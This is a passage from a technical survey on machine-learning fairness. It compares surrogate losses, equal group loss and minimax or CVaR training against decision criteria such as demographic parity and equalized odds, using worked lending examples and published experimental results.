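| Linear | 6.0 (81.0%) | 3.7 (89.2%) | 3.9 (63.6%) |
| Log-sigmoid | 5.2 (80.8%) | 4.3 (89.4%) | 3.9 (62.9%) |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 + s) | 5.1 (80.8%) | 3.5 (89.1%) | 3.3 (62.5%) |
| Sigmoid | 3.3 (80.2%) | 2.1 (88.9%) | 3.4 (62.9%) |
| Sigmoid with adjustable w | 2.9 (80.5%) | 1.4 (88.9%) | 3.0 (62.7%) |

The adjustable sigmoid had the smallest gap on all three datasets, but the choice of surrogate mattered much less than having a constraint at all. Even the linear surrogate removed between 67% and 86% of the gap. This fits the finding by Lohaus and colleagues that linear constraints usually work better with simple models, but it doesn't show how the five surrogates would compare on flexible models.

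The difference between surrogates is clear only on Adult, where the gap fell from 6.0 points with the linear surrogate to 2.9 (standard deviations of 2 points and 1 point). On COMPAS the surrogates differ by less than a point, and the standard deviations are between 1 and 2 points. On Bank Marketing the standard deviations are 3 to 4 points, partly because the smaller group has only 1,978 of the 41,188 clients, with about 495 in the test data. Yao and colleagues show that the variance of a measured selection gap is at most (1/n(A) + 1/n(B)) / 4, where n(A) and n(B) are the sizes of the two groups. With groups of this size, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points.

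The adjustable sigmoid also had an advantage in tuning, because Yao and colleagues chose w from five values based on how fair the actual decisions were on a separate part of the data.

On Adult, their fairest classifier was wrong about 19.5% of people, compared with 24% for SearchFair's flexible model. So a nearly fair classifier for these data doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. The two error rates aren't strictly comparable, because Lohaus and colleagues removed several features, including capital gains.

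Yao and colleagues also tried to correct the surrogate during training. Their "balanced surrogate" multiplies φ in group B by a factor

λ = [(average of φ in A) − (gap in selection rates)] / (average of φ in B),

which makes the surrogate gap zero for the current classifier. (This λ is unrelated to the one in SearchFair.) The method then retrains the classifier, recalculates the factor and repeats until the factor settles. For the ordinary sigmoid and the eight applicants, the first factor would be about 0.14. On Adult, the correction reduced the selection gap from 6.0 to 5.3 points with the linear surrogate and from 5.1 to 4.2 with the hinge, but it increased the gap from 2.9 to 3.7 with the adjustable sigmoid. Yao and colleagues suggest that once the surrogate gap is small, reducing it further may fit the training data too closely.

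### When the decision is a lottery

The sigmoid would be an exact surrogate if the bank decided by lottery, lending to each applicant with probability σ(s). A group's expected selection rate would then be the average of σ(s) over its members. Buyl and colleagues use this interpretation in FAIRRET, a set of penalties that developers can add to a neural network's loss. They acknowledge that a decision-maker may not want the noise a lottery adds, and that in practice someone may still apply a fixed threshold to the probabilities.

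If the bank applies a threshold instead of a lottery, its decisions may no longer be fair. Suppose four applicants in group A each have a probability of 0.55, and four in group B have probabilities of 0.9, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.4. Both groups average 0.55, so a lottery would approve them at the same rate on average. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank lends to all four applicants in group A but only one in group B.

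FAIRRET has two kinds of penalty. One measures how far each group's rate is from the overall rate. The other finds the closest set of scores that would be fair and penalizes the distance to it. Buyl and colleagues tested both on four datasets. For demographic parity and equal opportunity, both penalties reduced unfairness with little loss in how well the model ranked people, and the second worked better. Unfairness was much harder to reduce for predictive parity and for an equal ratio of false negatives to false positives, two criteria whose denominators depend on the decisions themselves. For these, the second penalty often made both fairness and ranking worse. Buyl and colleagues calculated unfairness from the probabilities, so their results describe a bank that uses the lottery. A bank with a fixed threshold would have to measure the unfairness of its own decisions.

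## When does a guarantee on the loss become a guarantee on decisions?

Equal group loss guarantees fair decisions under any one of three extra conditions. The first is that a bank chooses a loss whose group average is the rate that the fairness criterion compares. The second is that the loss is so small in every group that it leaves little room for unequal treatment. The third is that the groups also have equal base rates and equal selection rates. Each guarantee has a short proof but also has limits.

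### A loss that is the criterion

Equal average 0-1 loss among repayers is the same condition as equal opportunity, because a repayer's loss is 1 only if the bank refuses them. A group's average 0-1 loss among defaulters is its false positive rate, so equalized odds holds if both averages are equal across groups. Demographic parity uses a different loss, which is 1 for every loan and 0 for every refusal, regardless of the applicant. The average of this loss over a group is the group's selection rate, so demographic parity holds if the averages are equal across groups.

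Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, write all three criteria as differences between group risks. They keep one loss throughout, which is 1 for every refusal, and change only the people they average over: the whole group for demographic parity, the repayers for equal opportunity, and the repayers and defaulters in turn for equalized odds. (Counting refusals instead of loans doesn't matter, because the gap between two groups is the same either way.)

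These guarantees are exact, but only because "loss" is defined very broadly. A loss of 1 for every loan doesn't measure how well the bank predicts repayment, and a bank that minimized it would lend to nobody, so the bank needs a different loss for accuracy. *Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), an economic analysis of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, first uses one loss to measure both and then extends the results to two separate losses.

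The argument also depends on the 0-1 loss. Suppose every repayer in group A scores 0.6, while in group B 80% of repayers score 0.8 and 20% score 0.2. The average squared loss among repayers is 0.16 in both groups. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank lends to all the repayers in A and 80% of those in B. So equal loss among repayers doesn't guarantee equal opportunity if the loss is computed from the score rather than the decision.

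A similar argument works for what applicants gain. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives conditions under which equal average utility amounts to a familiar fairness criterion. Write u for the value of a loan to a repayer and v for the value of a refusal. The average utility among a group's repayers is then

v + (true positive rate) × (u − v).

If u and v differ from each other but are the same in both groups, equal average utility among repayers is equivalent to equal opportunity. Equalized odds adds the same condition for defaulters. The equivalence can fail when utilities differ between groups. For example, if a refusal is worth 0 to everyone but a loan is worth 10 to repayers in group A and 5 to those in group B, a true positive rate of 80% in both groups satisfies equal opportunity but gives repayers average utilities of 8 and 4.

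All of this concerns true rates in the population, while a bank sees only a sample. Bastian and colleagues generalize an earlier theorem that bounds the difference. For a classifier that somebody fixed before looking at the data, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

true gap ≤ observed gap + √(ln(4√m(A)/δ) / 2m(A)) + √(ln(4√m(B)/δ) / 2m(B)),

where m(A) and m(B) are the numbers of people in the two averages. For equal opportunity, these are the repayers in each group. With 1,000 repayers in each and 95% confidence, an observed gap of zero guarantees only that the true gap is at most 12.5 points. With 10,000 in each, the limit is 4.2 points. Simpler bounds are tighter for a single fixed classifier. The advantage of this one is that it also covers classifiers chosen with the help of the data, if they make their decisions at random from a set of rules. The bound then has an extra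 term that grows as training moves further from the choice made in advance.

### General fairness

Oneto and Chiappa define a condition that covers more than yes-or-no outcomes. They divide the outcome, such as a salary, into K ranges, and the sensitive attribute, such as age, into Q ranges. P(k, q) is the share of people in attribute range q, with a true outcome in range k, whose prediction also falls in range k. A model is ε-general fair if

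(1 / KQ²) × Σ |P(k, q) − P(k, r)| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over all outcome ranges k and all pairs of attribute ranges q and r. In other words, the model has to put people in their correct salary range about equally often at every age.

The second definition, ε-loss general fairness, replaces each share P(k, q) with the average of a chosen loss over the same people. If the loss is 1 when the prediction falls outside the correct range and 0 otherwise, the two definitions are equivalent. With two outcomes, two groups and ε = 0, they both become equalized odds. If a single range covers all the outcomes, the second definition instead becomes equal group loss. The framework therefore includes both the condition that guarantees equalized odds and the one that doesn't, which differ in whether the loss is averaged separately for each true outcome.

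With more than two outcomes, general fairness no longer guarantees equalized odds in the usual sense that people with the same true outcome receive each prediction equally often in every group. Suppose a model puts 80% of middle earners in the correct range in both groups, but puts the other 20% in the top range in group A and in the bottom range in group B. The shares of correct predictions are equal, so these middle earners contribute nothing to the sum, even though the mistakes favour group A and harm group B. This can't happen with two outcomes, because there is only one wrong answer.

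The tolerance ε also permits more than it seems to. With two outcomes and two groups, the sum has eight terms. Four of them compare a group with itself and are zero, and the other four count each gap twice. The average is therefore a quarter of

(gap in true positive rates) + (gap in false positive rates),

so ε = 0.05 permits a 20-point gap in true positive rates if the false positive rates are equal. The training problem in the same survey leaves out the division by KQ², which makes the same ε eight times as strict.

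The survey also includes the version that averages only over people with positive labels. The previous section discussed the form of it that Donini and others use for training. Oneto and Chiappa say that, with the 0-1 loss and no tolerance, the survey's version corresponds to "Equal False Positive Rates". But a mistake about a person with a positive label is a false negative, so the condition is equal false negative rates, or equal opportunity.

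### One weighted loss is not enough for equalized odds

Liang and colleagues adjust the loss for each group instead of averaging over only some of its members. To compare false positive rates, they give each bad loan a loss of 1 divided by the share of the group that would default. The division matters when base rates differ. If the bank makes 10 bad loans per 100 applicants in both groups, but 40 of every 100 applicants would default in group A and 50 in group B, the average losses without the division are equal, while the false positive rates are 25% and 20%.

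For equalized odds, they propose a loss for every loan, equal to

(share of the population with the applicant's label) / (share of the applicant's group with that label),

and no loss for a refusal. Write π for the share of the whole population that would repay. The average loss of a group is then

π × (true positive rate) + (1 − π) × (false positive rate).

The weights π and 1 − π are the same for every group, which removes the effect of different base rates. But the loss combines the two rates, so a higher true positive rate in one group can offset a lower false positive rate in another. Suppose the groups are the same size, and 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, so that π is 50%.

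| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |
| Selection rate | 58% | 48% |
| Weighted loss for loans | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The weighted losses are equal, but both rates differ by 30 points, so equalized odds fails. Demographic parity fails too. The formula that Liang and colleagues give for equalized odds has the same weakness, because it averages the signed gaps for the two labels, which can cancel. Bastian and colleagues average the absolute gaps instead. Their measure is 30 points in this example, and if both labels occur, it can be zero only if both gaps are zero.

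Equal average loss across groups does not guarantee equalized odds, whatever weights the loss uses. If a loss depends only on the decision, the label and the group, a group's average loss is a weighted sum of its true and false positive rates plus a constant. Setting the average losses of two groups equal gives one equation, but equalized odds requires two, one for each rate.

A second loss supplies the missing equation. If the bank uses the same weights but counts mistakes instead of loans, a group's average is

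π × (1 − true positive rate) + (1 − π) × (false positive rate).

Adding the two averages gives π + 2(1 − π) × (false positive rate). If both averages are equal across groups, the false positive rates must be equal, and so must the true positive rates. In the example, the weighted loss for mistakes is 0.1 in group A and 0.4 in group B, a difference that the first loss did not show.

### Small losses

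The ordinary error rate can also limit unfairness if it is small enough. A group's false negatives can't outnumber all its mistakes. With a base rate of p and an error rate of e, they make up a share p × FNR of the group, so p × FNR ≤ e. The same argument applies to false positives, which gives

FNR ≤ e / p and FPR ≤ e / (1 − p).

With an error rate of 5% and a base rate of 20%, the false positive rate is at most 6.25%, but the false negative rate can be as high as 25%. If the error rate is at least as large as the base rate, it puts no limit on the false negative rate. For example, a test with a 5% error rate could miss every patient with a disease that affects 5% of people.

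If two groups have false negative rates between 0 and some limit, their true positive rates can't differ by more than the larger limit. So

gap in true positive rates ≤ the larger of e(A)/p(A) and e(B)/p(B).

Equal error rates don't improve this bound, because the guarantee comes entirely from the losses being small. If both groups have a base rate of 20% and an error rate of 5%, all the mistakes could be wrongly refused loans in one group and wrongly granted loans in the other. The true positive rates would then be 75% and 100%.

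Zhao and Gordon trained an income classifier without a fairness penalty. Its error rate was 19.5% for men and 8.0% for women, and about 31% of the men and 11% of the women in the data were high earners. These figures limit the false negative rate to at most 63% for men and 73% for women. The guarantee is therefore weaker for women even though their error rate is lower, and the true positive rates could differ by as much as 73 points.

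For demographic parity, recall that a group's selection rate differs from its base rate by at most its error rate. Going from one group's selection rate to its base rate, then to the other group's base rate, and then to that group's selection rate gives

gap in selection rates ≤ |p(A) − p(B)| + e(A) + e(B).

If two groups have base rates of 30% and 20% and the classifier has a 5% error rate in each, their selection rates can differ by up to 20 percentage points. This happens when every error in the first group is a mistaken loan (35% selected) and every error in the second is a mistaken refusal (15% selected). As the error rates shrink, this maximum falls towards the 10-point gap in base rates. Small losses therefore bring a classifier close to demographic parity only if the base rates are close, although they bring it close to equalized odds either way.

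The guarantee also holds only relative to the recorded labels. Oneto and Chiappa describe police search data in which the label records whether officers searched a person, not whether the person had contraband. If officers search members of a minority on weaker suspicion, a model can predict the label perfectly and satisfy equalized odds while reproducing the officers' double standard.

### Small losses on the scores

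Bounds on the error rate extend to losses that depend on the score. At the usual threshold of 0.5, a wrong decision means that the model gave the true outcome a probability of one half or less. The squared loss is then at least 0.25, so four times the squared loss is at least 1. The log loss with base-2 logarithms is at least 1 too, since −log₂(0.5) = 1. In the case of the hinge loss, the margin is zero or negative, so 1 minus the margin is at least 1. If the decision is right, the 0-1 loss is zero, and none of the others can be less than zero. All three are therefore at least as large as the 0-1 loss for every applicant, and the same holds for the averages:

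e ≤ hinge loss, e ≤ base-2 log loss, e ≤ 4 × squared loss.

The earlier sections compute log loss with natural logarithms, so divide those values by 0.693 first. The next table shows how small the loss must be in both groups to guarantee that their true positive rates differ by at most 5 points.

| Smaller of the two base rates | Error rate or hinge loss | Squared loss | Log loss (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
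| 50% | 0.025 | 0.0063 | 0.0173 |
| 20% | 0.010 | 0.0025 | 0.0069 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0006 | 0.0017 |
| 1% | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |

Few models that make decisions about people come close to these figures. Among people with a calibrated score of s, the average squared loss is s × (1 − s), so a calibrated model would have a loss of 0.0025 if it gave everyone a score of about 0.0025 or 0.9975. The applicant's features would have to determine the outcome almost completely. In the earlier example with calibrated scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the squared loss was 0.187, so the bound allows an error rate of up to 75%. The actual rate was 29%.

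A different threshold changes the multipliers. If the bank lends only above 0.8, it refuses a repayer who scores 0.8, although that person's squared loss is just 0.04. The multiplier rises from 4 to 25 for the squared loss and from 1.4 to 4.5 for the natural log loss.

Averaging the loss over repayers alone makes the guarantee much stronger. The bound no longer depends on the base rate, and a very low loss among defaulters can't offset a high loss among repayers, as it can in the group's overall average. At a threshold of 0.5, the false negative rate is at most four times the average squared loss among repayers. If that loss is 0.01 in both groups, the bank refuses at most 4% of repayers in each group, even if repayers make up only 1% of the group. The true positive rates then differ by at most 4 percentage points.

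An upper bound keeps a group's error rate low when its loss is small, but it doesn't ensure that groups with equal losses have equal error rates. In the example with scores of 0.6 in one group and 0.8 or 0.2 in the other, the squared loss among repayers was 0.16 in both groups. The false negative rates were 0% and 20%, both within the 64% limit.

Bastian and colleagues face the same difficulty when a set of classifiers votes on each decision. By a standard result, the vote's error rate is at most twice the voters' average error rate. If that average is 10% in both groups, the vote could still be wrong about nobody in group A and 20% of group B. This happens if a tenth of the voters are wrong about each person in A, while half the voters, just enough to decide the vote, are wrong about each person in a fifth of B. No voters are wrong about the rest of B. To limit the gap between groups, Bastian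 and colleagues therefore need lower bounds on each group's loss as well as upper bounds.

### Equal base rates and equal selection rates

Equality of the losses becomes useful once the bank also fixes how many people it selects. As an earlier section showed, the base rate, the selection rate and the error rate together determine a group's whole table of outcomes. If all three are equal in two groups, equal opportunity and equalized odds follow, as does any other criterion that depends only on the table. (Demographic parity holds by assumption.)

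Something stronger is true as well. If two groups have the same base rate p and the same selection rate, the formula for false negatives gives

gap in true positive rates = |e(A) − e(B)| / 2p.

In this case, equal error rates are necessary and sufficient for both equal opportunity and equalized odds. For example, if 20% of each group would repay and the bank lends to 20% of each, error rates of 6% and 10% mean that the bank refuses 15% of the repayers in the first group and 25% in the second.

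The same formulas imply, as Dwork and colleagues point out, that when a quota fixes the number of people selected from a group, the most accurate classifier has both the fewest false positives and the fewest false negatives. If a bank must make a fixed number of loans, replacing a borrower who would default with one who would repay removes one error of each kind. Without a quota, the bank can lower its error rate by making fewer bad loans while also refusing more people who would have repaid.

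All three equalities are needed to guarantee equalized odds, which failed in each of the three examples where only two held. The credit-history example had equal base rates and error rates, but selection rates of 40% and 60%. The bank that picked perfectly in one group and at random in the other had equal base rates and selection rates, but very different error rates. The bank that refused 15 good borrowers in one group and made 15 bad loans in the other had equal selection rates and error rates, but unequal base rates.

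If base rates and error rates are equal across groups, equal true positive rates or equal false positive rates can replace equal selection rates. Predictive parity usually can too, but it fails when the error rate equals the base rate. There are then as many false positives as true positives, so half of all loans go bad however many the bank makes. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, 20 of whom would repay. In group A, the bank makes one good loan and one bad one. In group B, it makes 20 good loans and 20 bad ones. Both groups have a 20% error rate, and half of the loans in each go bad, but the true positive rate is 5% in A and 100% in B.

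The guarantee is weaker when selection rates and error rates are only nearly equal across groups. If the groups have the same base rate p, their selection rates differ by at most b, and their error rates differ by at most c, then their true positive rates differ by at most (b + c) / (2p). When b and c are both 2 percentage points, this limit is 10 points for a base rate of 20% and 40 points for a base rate of 5%.

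Base rates depend on the population and the labels, so the bank can't equalize them by training a different classifier. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* recommends examining base rates before enforcing or relying on demographic parity. Demographic parity is popular in law and practice partly because a bank can check selection rates without knowing who would repay. To check base rates and error rates, however, the bank needs reliable labels.

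### What each premise secures

In the table, "no" means that the premise alone doesn't guarantee the criterion, though a particular classifier may still satisfy it. The premises about small losses limit the size of the gaps but don't guarantee that they are zero.

| Premise | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal group loss (0-1, log, squared or hinge) | no | no | no |
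| Equal 0-1 loss among people with positive labels (repayers) | no | yes | no |
| Equal 0-1 loss for each label separately | only if base rates are equal or decisions are unrelated to the labels | yes | yes |
| Equal average of a loss of 1 for every loan | yes | no | no |
| Equal weighted loss for loans | only if base rates are equal | no | no |
| Equal weighted losses for loans and for mistakes | only if base rates are equal or decisions are unrelated to the labels | yes | yes |
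| Error rate of zero in both groups | only if base rates are equal | yes | yes |
| Error rate of at most e in both groups | gap at most the base-rate gap + 2e | gap at most e / (smaller base rate) | also, gap in false positive rates at most e / (1 − larger base rate) |
| Squared loss of at most L in both groups, threshold 0.5 | as above, with e = 4L | as above, with e = 4L | as above, with e = 4L |
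| Equal base rates and error rates | no | no | no |
| Equal base rates, error rates and selection rates | yes, by assumption | yes | yes |

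## What happens to decisions when a model is trained on group losses?

Training on group losses can make decisions more equal by one criterion and less equal by another. The guarantees in the previous section require conditions that real populations rarely meet, so the effect depends on the data and has to be measured. The papers that introduced these training methods, mostly between 2019 and 2022, cover losses in much more detail than decisions.

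### Penalties, caps and worst cases

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.05 in group A and 0.20 in group B, and the groups are the same size. Ordinary training minimizes only the average loss, 0.125. A developer who also cares about each group's loss can choose a different objective.

| Aim | What training does |
|---|---|
| Penalize the difference | minimizes the average loss plus a penalty that grows with the gap between the groups |
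| Cap every group loss | minimizes the average loss among models whose loss is at most γ in every group |
| Minimize the worst-group loss | makes the largest group loss as small as possible |

One penalty that Williamson and Menon consider is λ times the standard deviation of the group losses, which for two equal-sized groups is half the gap. As long as B has the higher loss, the objective is then

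[(1 − λ) / 2] × L(A) + [(1 + λ) / 2] × L(B).

With λ = 0.5, training gives B's loss three times the weight of A's. With λ = 1, only B's loss counts. With λ = 3, the objective is 2 × L(B) − L(A), so training can lower it by making the model worse for group A. If B's loss stays at 0.20, raising A's from 0.05 to 0.20 would lower the objective from 0.35 to 0.20, although neither group benefits.

Williamson and Menon require that the objective never fall when a group's loss rises, which excludes this penalty for λ above 1. The penalty is convex as a function of the group losses, although they say it fails a separate requirement of convexity.

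*Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) studies the cap under the name "bounded group loss". The cap can differ between groups. If no model can meet it for some group, the developer needs more data about that group or more informative features. The cap doesn't require groups to have equal losses, because it puts no limit on how low a group's loss can go.

### Conditional value at risk

Williamson and Menon's main proposal is an objective that moves gradually from the average loss to the worst-group loss. It uses the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the worst outcomes of an investment. Here the outcomes are group losses, and a setting α between 0 and 1 determines how many of them to ignore. The measure is the average over the worst 1 − α share:

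CVaR = the minimum over ρ of ρ + E[max(0, L − ρ)] / (1 − α),

where L is the loss of a randomly chosen group. The number ρ acts as a cut-off, and groups with a loss below it don't count.

For losses of 0.05 and 0.20 and α = 0.5, the worst half is group B, so the CVaR should be 0.20. The formula gives the same value. With ρ = 0.10, for example, group A contributes nothing and group B exceeds the cut-off by 0.10, which gives 0.10 + (0.5 × 0.10) / 0.5 = 0.20. Any ρ from 0.05 to 0.20 gives this value, which is the minimum. With α = 0.2, the worst 80% consists of all of B and three fifths of A, so the CVaR is (50 × 0.20 + 30 × 0.05) / 80, or about 0.144. As α approaches 0, the CVaR approaches the average loss of 0.125.

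With two equally weighted groups, every α from 0.5 upwards gives the same objective, the larger of the two losses. If the groups count in proportion to their size, singling out a small group with the larger loss takes a higher α. If B is 10% of the population, for example, the worst half at α = 0.5 contains all of B and many members of A, and its average loss is just 0.08. The formula that Williamson and Menon give for training on a sample avoids this by weighting all groups equally.

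### Equality by making one group worse off

Suppose 0.20 is the lowest loss that any available model achieves in group B, while group A's loss can be as low as 0.05. Equal group loss then requires the developer to raise A's loss to at least 0.20. Minimax training does not require this, because raising A's loss cannot bring the worst-group loss below 0.20.

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, gave a general argument that compares a minimax model with one that has the same error rate g in every group. Minimax training makes the worst-group error rate as small as possible, so no group's error rate under the minimax model can exceed g. If a group's error rate is below g, equalizing error rates at g would only harm that group.

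Most of the families assessed by a tool that predicts which children are at risk of abuse at home may be disadvantaged. If so, making predictions worse for one group of these families to match another takes nothing from the privileged. *Active Sampling for Minmax Fairness* (Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues, 2022) describes minimax methods as "leveling up" because they worsen a group's results only if that helps the worst-off group.

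However, the minimax aim alone doesn't protect group A. If B's loss can't go below 0.20, a model with losses of 0.05 for A and 0.20 for B is no better by this standard than one with 0.19 and 0.20. Diana and colleagues break such ties by capping each group's error and choosing the model with the lowest overall error that meets the cap. In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) consider only Pareto-optimal models, for which no other model is at least as good for every group and better for one, and choose the one with the smallest worst-group loss. If a Pareto-optimal model with equal losses exists, they choose it.

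With two groups, the Pareto-optimal model with the smallest gap in losses is also the minimax model, but with three groups these can be different models. Suppose one model has group losses of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.20, and another has 0.12, 0.12 and 0.21. The second has the smaller gap, 0.09 instead of 0.15, but it is worse for both the best-off and the worst-off group. Minimax training picks the first because its highest group loss is lower.

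If policy requires equal losses anyway, Martinez and colleagues suggest starting from their model and deliberately degrading it for the groups that do better. They proved that this leaves no group worse off than it would be under any equal-loss model that training could find directly. It at least makes the degradation visible and leaves the choice to policymakers.

### Unequal losses from equal noise

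Khani and Liang (2020) showed in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* that the gap in loss between groups can persist even with unlimited data, unbiased labels and the same measurement noise for everyone.

In one of their examples, which can be read as being about students, a university predicts a student's true knowledge from an exam score. The score equals the knowledge plus random noise with a variance of 1. Group A is twice as large as B. Its members have an average knowledge of 1, with a variance of 0.5, while members of B have an average of 4, with a variance of 1. Because the scores are noisy, the best linear prediction pulls everyone towards the overall average of 2:

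prediction = (8/11) × score + 6/11.

The overall average is closer to A's than to B's, so the university underestimates B by 0.55 on average and overestimates A by 0.27. If the prediction can also use the group, it becomes 0.4 × score + 0.6 for A and 0.4 × score + 2.4 for B, and the average error is zero in both groups.

Khani and Liang studied numerical predictions, not yes-or-no decisions. To turn the predictions into decisions, suppose the university admits everyone with a prediction above 2.5, and two students, one from each group, both have a true knowledge of 3.

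| | Prediction ignores group | Prediction uses group |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared loss, group A | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Average squared loss, group B | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Chance of admission, student from A | 62% | 4% |
| Chance of admission, student from B | 62% | 99.7% |

Using the group lowers both losses and narrows the gap between them from 0.26 to 0.18, so a developer with any of the three aims would prefer to use it. But it also gives two equally able students completely different chances of admission. Khani and Liang measure this kind of difference separately, by comparing the losses of people who have the same true features but belong to different groups, and prove that using the group increases it.

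Experiments on three real datasets tested the theory by adding noise to features or leaving features out. This increased the loss gap for secondary-school grades and for crime rates in US communities, where the groups differ in their averages and variances. It did not change the gap for law students' grades, where the groups are similar.

### What minimax training does to a bank's loans

A small lending example shows the effect on decisions more directly. Each group has 100 applicants, half of whom would repay, and the bank knows only how long each applicant has had credit.

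| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Long history (all would repay) | 32 | 42 |
| Short history, would repay | 18 | 8 |
| Short history, would default | 5 | 20 |
| No history (all would default) | 45 | 30 |

The bank lends to everyone with a long history and rejects everyone with no history, so it only has to decide about people with a short history. Of these, 26 would repay and 25 would default, so a bank that minimizes the overall error rate lends to all of them. The error rate is then 5% in group A and 20% in group B. If the bank can use a lottery, it lends to 58% of the people with a short history when each group's error rate is capped at 15%, and to 40% under the minimax aim.

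| | Lowest overall error | Cap of 15% | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, A / B | 5% / 20% | 10.4% / 15% | 12.8% / 12.8% |
| Overall error rate | 12.5% | 12.7% | 12.8% |
| Selection rate, A / B | 55% / 70% | 45% / 58% | 41% / 53% |
| True positive rate, A / B | 100% / 100% | 85% / 93% | 78% / 90% |
| False positive rate, A / B | 10% / 40% | 6% / 23% | 4% / 16% |

Minimax training equalizes the groups' losses and barely lowers overall accuracy. It narrows the gap in selection rates from 15 points to 12 and the gap in false positive rates from 30 points to 12. But it also opens a 12-point gap in true positive rates, which were equal before, so a bank that used equal opportunity as its standard would judge the original classifier fair and the new one unfair. Penalizing the gap in losses has the same result here, because any λ above 0.04 leads to the minimax rule.

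Without a lottery, the minimax bank refuses everyone with a short history. Group A then becomes the group with the worst loss, at 18%, and the true positive rates are 64% and 84%.

Diana and colleagues' algorithm also produces a lottery. It simulates a game between a learner and a regulator. In each round, the learner trains a model on a weighted average of the group losses. The regulator then multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, so groups with higher losses count for more in the next round. With losses of 0.05 and 0.20 and η = 1, equal weights become 46% and 54%. The final classifier picks one of the trained models at random, so two applicants with identical features can get different answers.

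For K groups, the algorithm gets within ε of the lowest possible worst-group loss after ln K / (2ε²) rounds. For two groups and ε = 0.01, that is about 3,500 rounds. The guarantee assumes the learner finds the best model in every round, which is realistic for least-squares regression. No efficient method exists for the 0-1 loss, so Diana and colleagues had to use approximations that the theory doesn't cover.

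The same framework lets a bank control its decisions more directly, by capping each group's false positive or false negative rate instead of its overall error rate. The cap also limits the gap between groups. Minimizing only the worst group's false positive rate would be pointless, as Diana and colleagues note, because a bank can bring it to zero by lending to nobody.

### The early experiments

Williamson and Menon did measure decisions, but only by the gap in true positive rates between groups. They trained linear models with the CVaR objective on artificial data and on the Adult census data, with men and women as the groups, varying α from 0.1 to 0.9 over 100 random splits of the data. They compared the results with a standard support vector machine and with the method of Donini and others, which constrains average scores among people with positive labels. As α increased, the gap shrank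 and accuracy fell. On the one split where they compared all the methods, this trade-off was generally competitive with that of Donini and others.

This is some evidence that more equal losses can bring more equal opportunity, but part of the effect may come from the training setup. The training gave people with positive and negative labels equal total weight, as the balanced error rate does, so on Adult the group losses reflect true positive rates more closely than ordinary losses would. The complexity penalty was also tuned with the procedure of Donini and others, which takes the fairness of actual decisions into account.

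The paper does not report the gaps between groups in selection rates or false positive rates. Its appendix graphs a quantity labelled as a violation of demographic parity, but this is the difference between the groups' error rates (0-1 error). Readers who rely on the label would think the method had equalized selection rates.

Agarwal and colleagues provide no comparable evidence for caps. They developed one algorithm for bounded group loss and another for demographic parity, but describe experiments only with the second. Their version of demographic parity, like Chzhen and Schreuder's, makes selection rates equal across groups at any threshold, which a cap on the loss does not guarantee.

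Martinez and colleagues tested their method on four tasks: predicting income from the Adult data, deaths in intensive care from hospital notes, types of skin lesion from images, and credit risk from the German Credit data. They report that it did well against earlier fairness methods, including one by Zafar and colleagues. Diana and colleagues found cases in regression and classification where minimax training was clearly better than equalizing error rates. Both papers measure success by group losses, so their results support the case against achieving equality by harming some groups. They don't establish that lower losses for the worst-off group led to fairer selection.

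### Risk measures in 2026

The most detailed recent evidence on decisions comes from Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*. Their method, which builds on one they published in 2025, first separates people by true label and then compares the groups within each label. For two groups with population shares a and b within a label, the combined loss is

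a × L(A) + b × L(B) + κ × a × b × |L(A) − L(B)|,

with κ between 0 and 1. For equal-sized groups with losses of 0.05 and 0.20 and κ = 1, this is 0.1625, as if B's loss had three times the weight of A's. Because κ can't exceed 1, the weight of the better-off group is never negative, so training has no incentive to harm it. A second penalty of the same form then discourages differences between the labels.

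An objective that separates the labels is closer to equalized odds than a plain group loss is. Dentcheva and Tian measured the ratio of the smallest group true positive rate to the largest, which is 1 under equal opportunity. They used the Adult data and US census records on public health insurance. For the insurance task, they trained on data from California and tested on eight states, including California. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

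| Data and groups | Support vector machine | Covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues | Dentcheva and Tian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Adult, three racial groups | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Insurance, sex | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Insurance, five racial groups | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Insurance, ten groups by sex and race | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The new method did at least as well as the others in every row. When 20% of the training records listed the wrong sex, its ratio stayed at about 0.95, while those of two other fairness methods fell to 0.90. On Adult, it had a slightly better F1 score, a measure of accuracy, than the plain support vector machine. On the insurance data, its F1 score was higher in five states and lower in Texas, Florida and Georgia.

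But the penalty on group differences didn't always produce the improvement. On Adult, raising it from 0 to 1 increased the ratio for men and women from 0.85 to 0.95. On the insurance data, the same change had almost no effect, and the gain came from the penalty on differences between labels, which doesn't take group membership into account.

A ratio can also improve while the gap stays the same. True positive rates of 30% and 40% give a ratio of 0.75, while 60% and 70% give 0.86, though the gap is 10 points in both cases. If balancing the labels made the model select more people in every group, some of the improvement on the insurance data could have come from higher rates overall rather than a smaller gap. Selection rates and false positive rates would help show whether this happened, but Dentcheva and Tian don't report gaps in either.

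Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, address a different weakness, which is that a developer sees group losses only in a sample. They proved upper limits on the true CVaR of the group losses. (In their notation α is the share of worst cases to include, not to ignore.) With 95% confidence, the true value exceeds the observed one by at most

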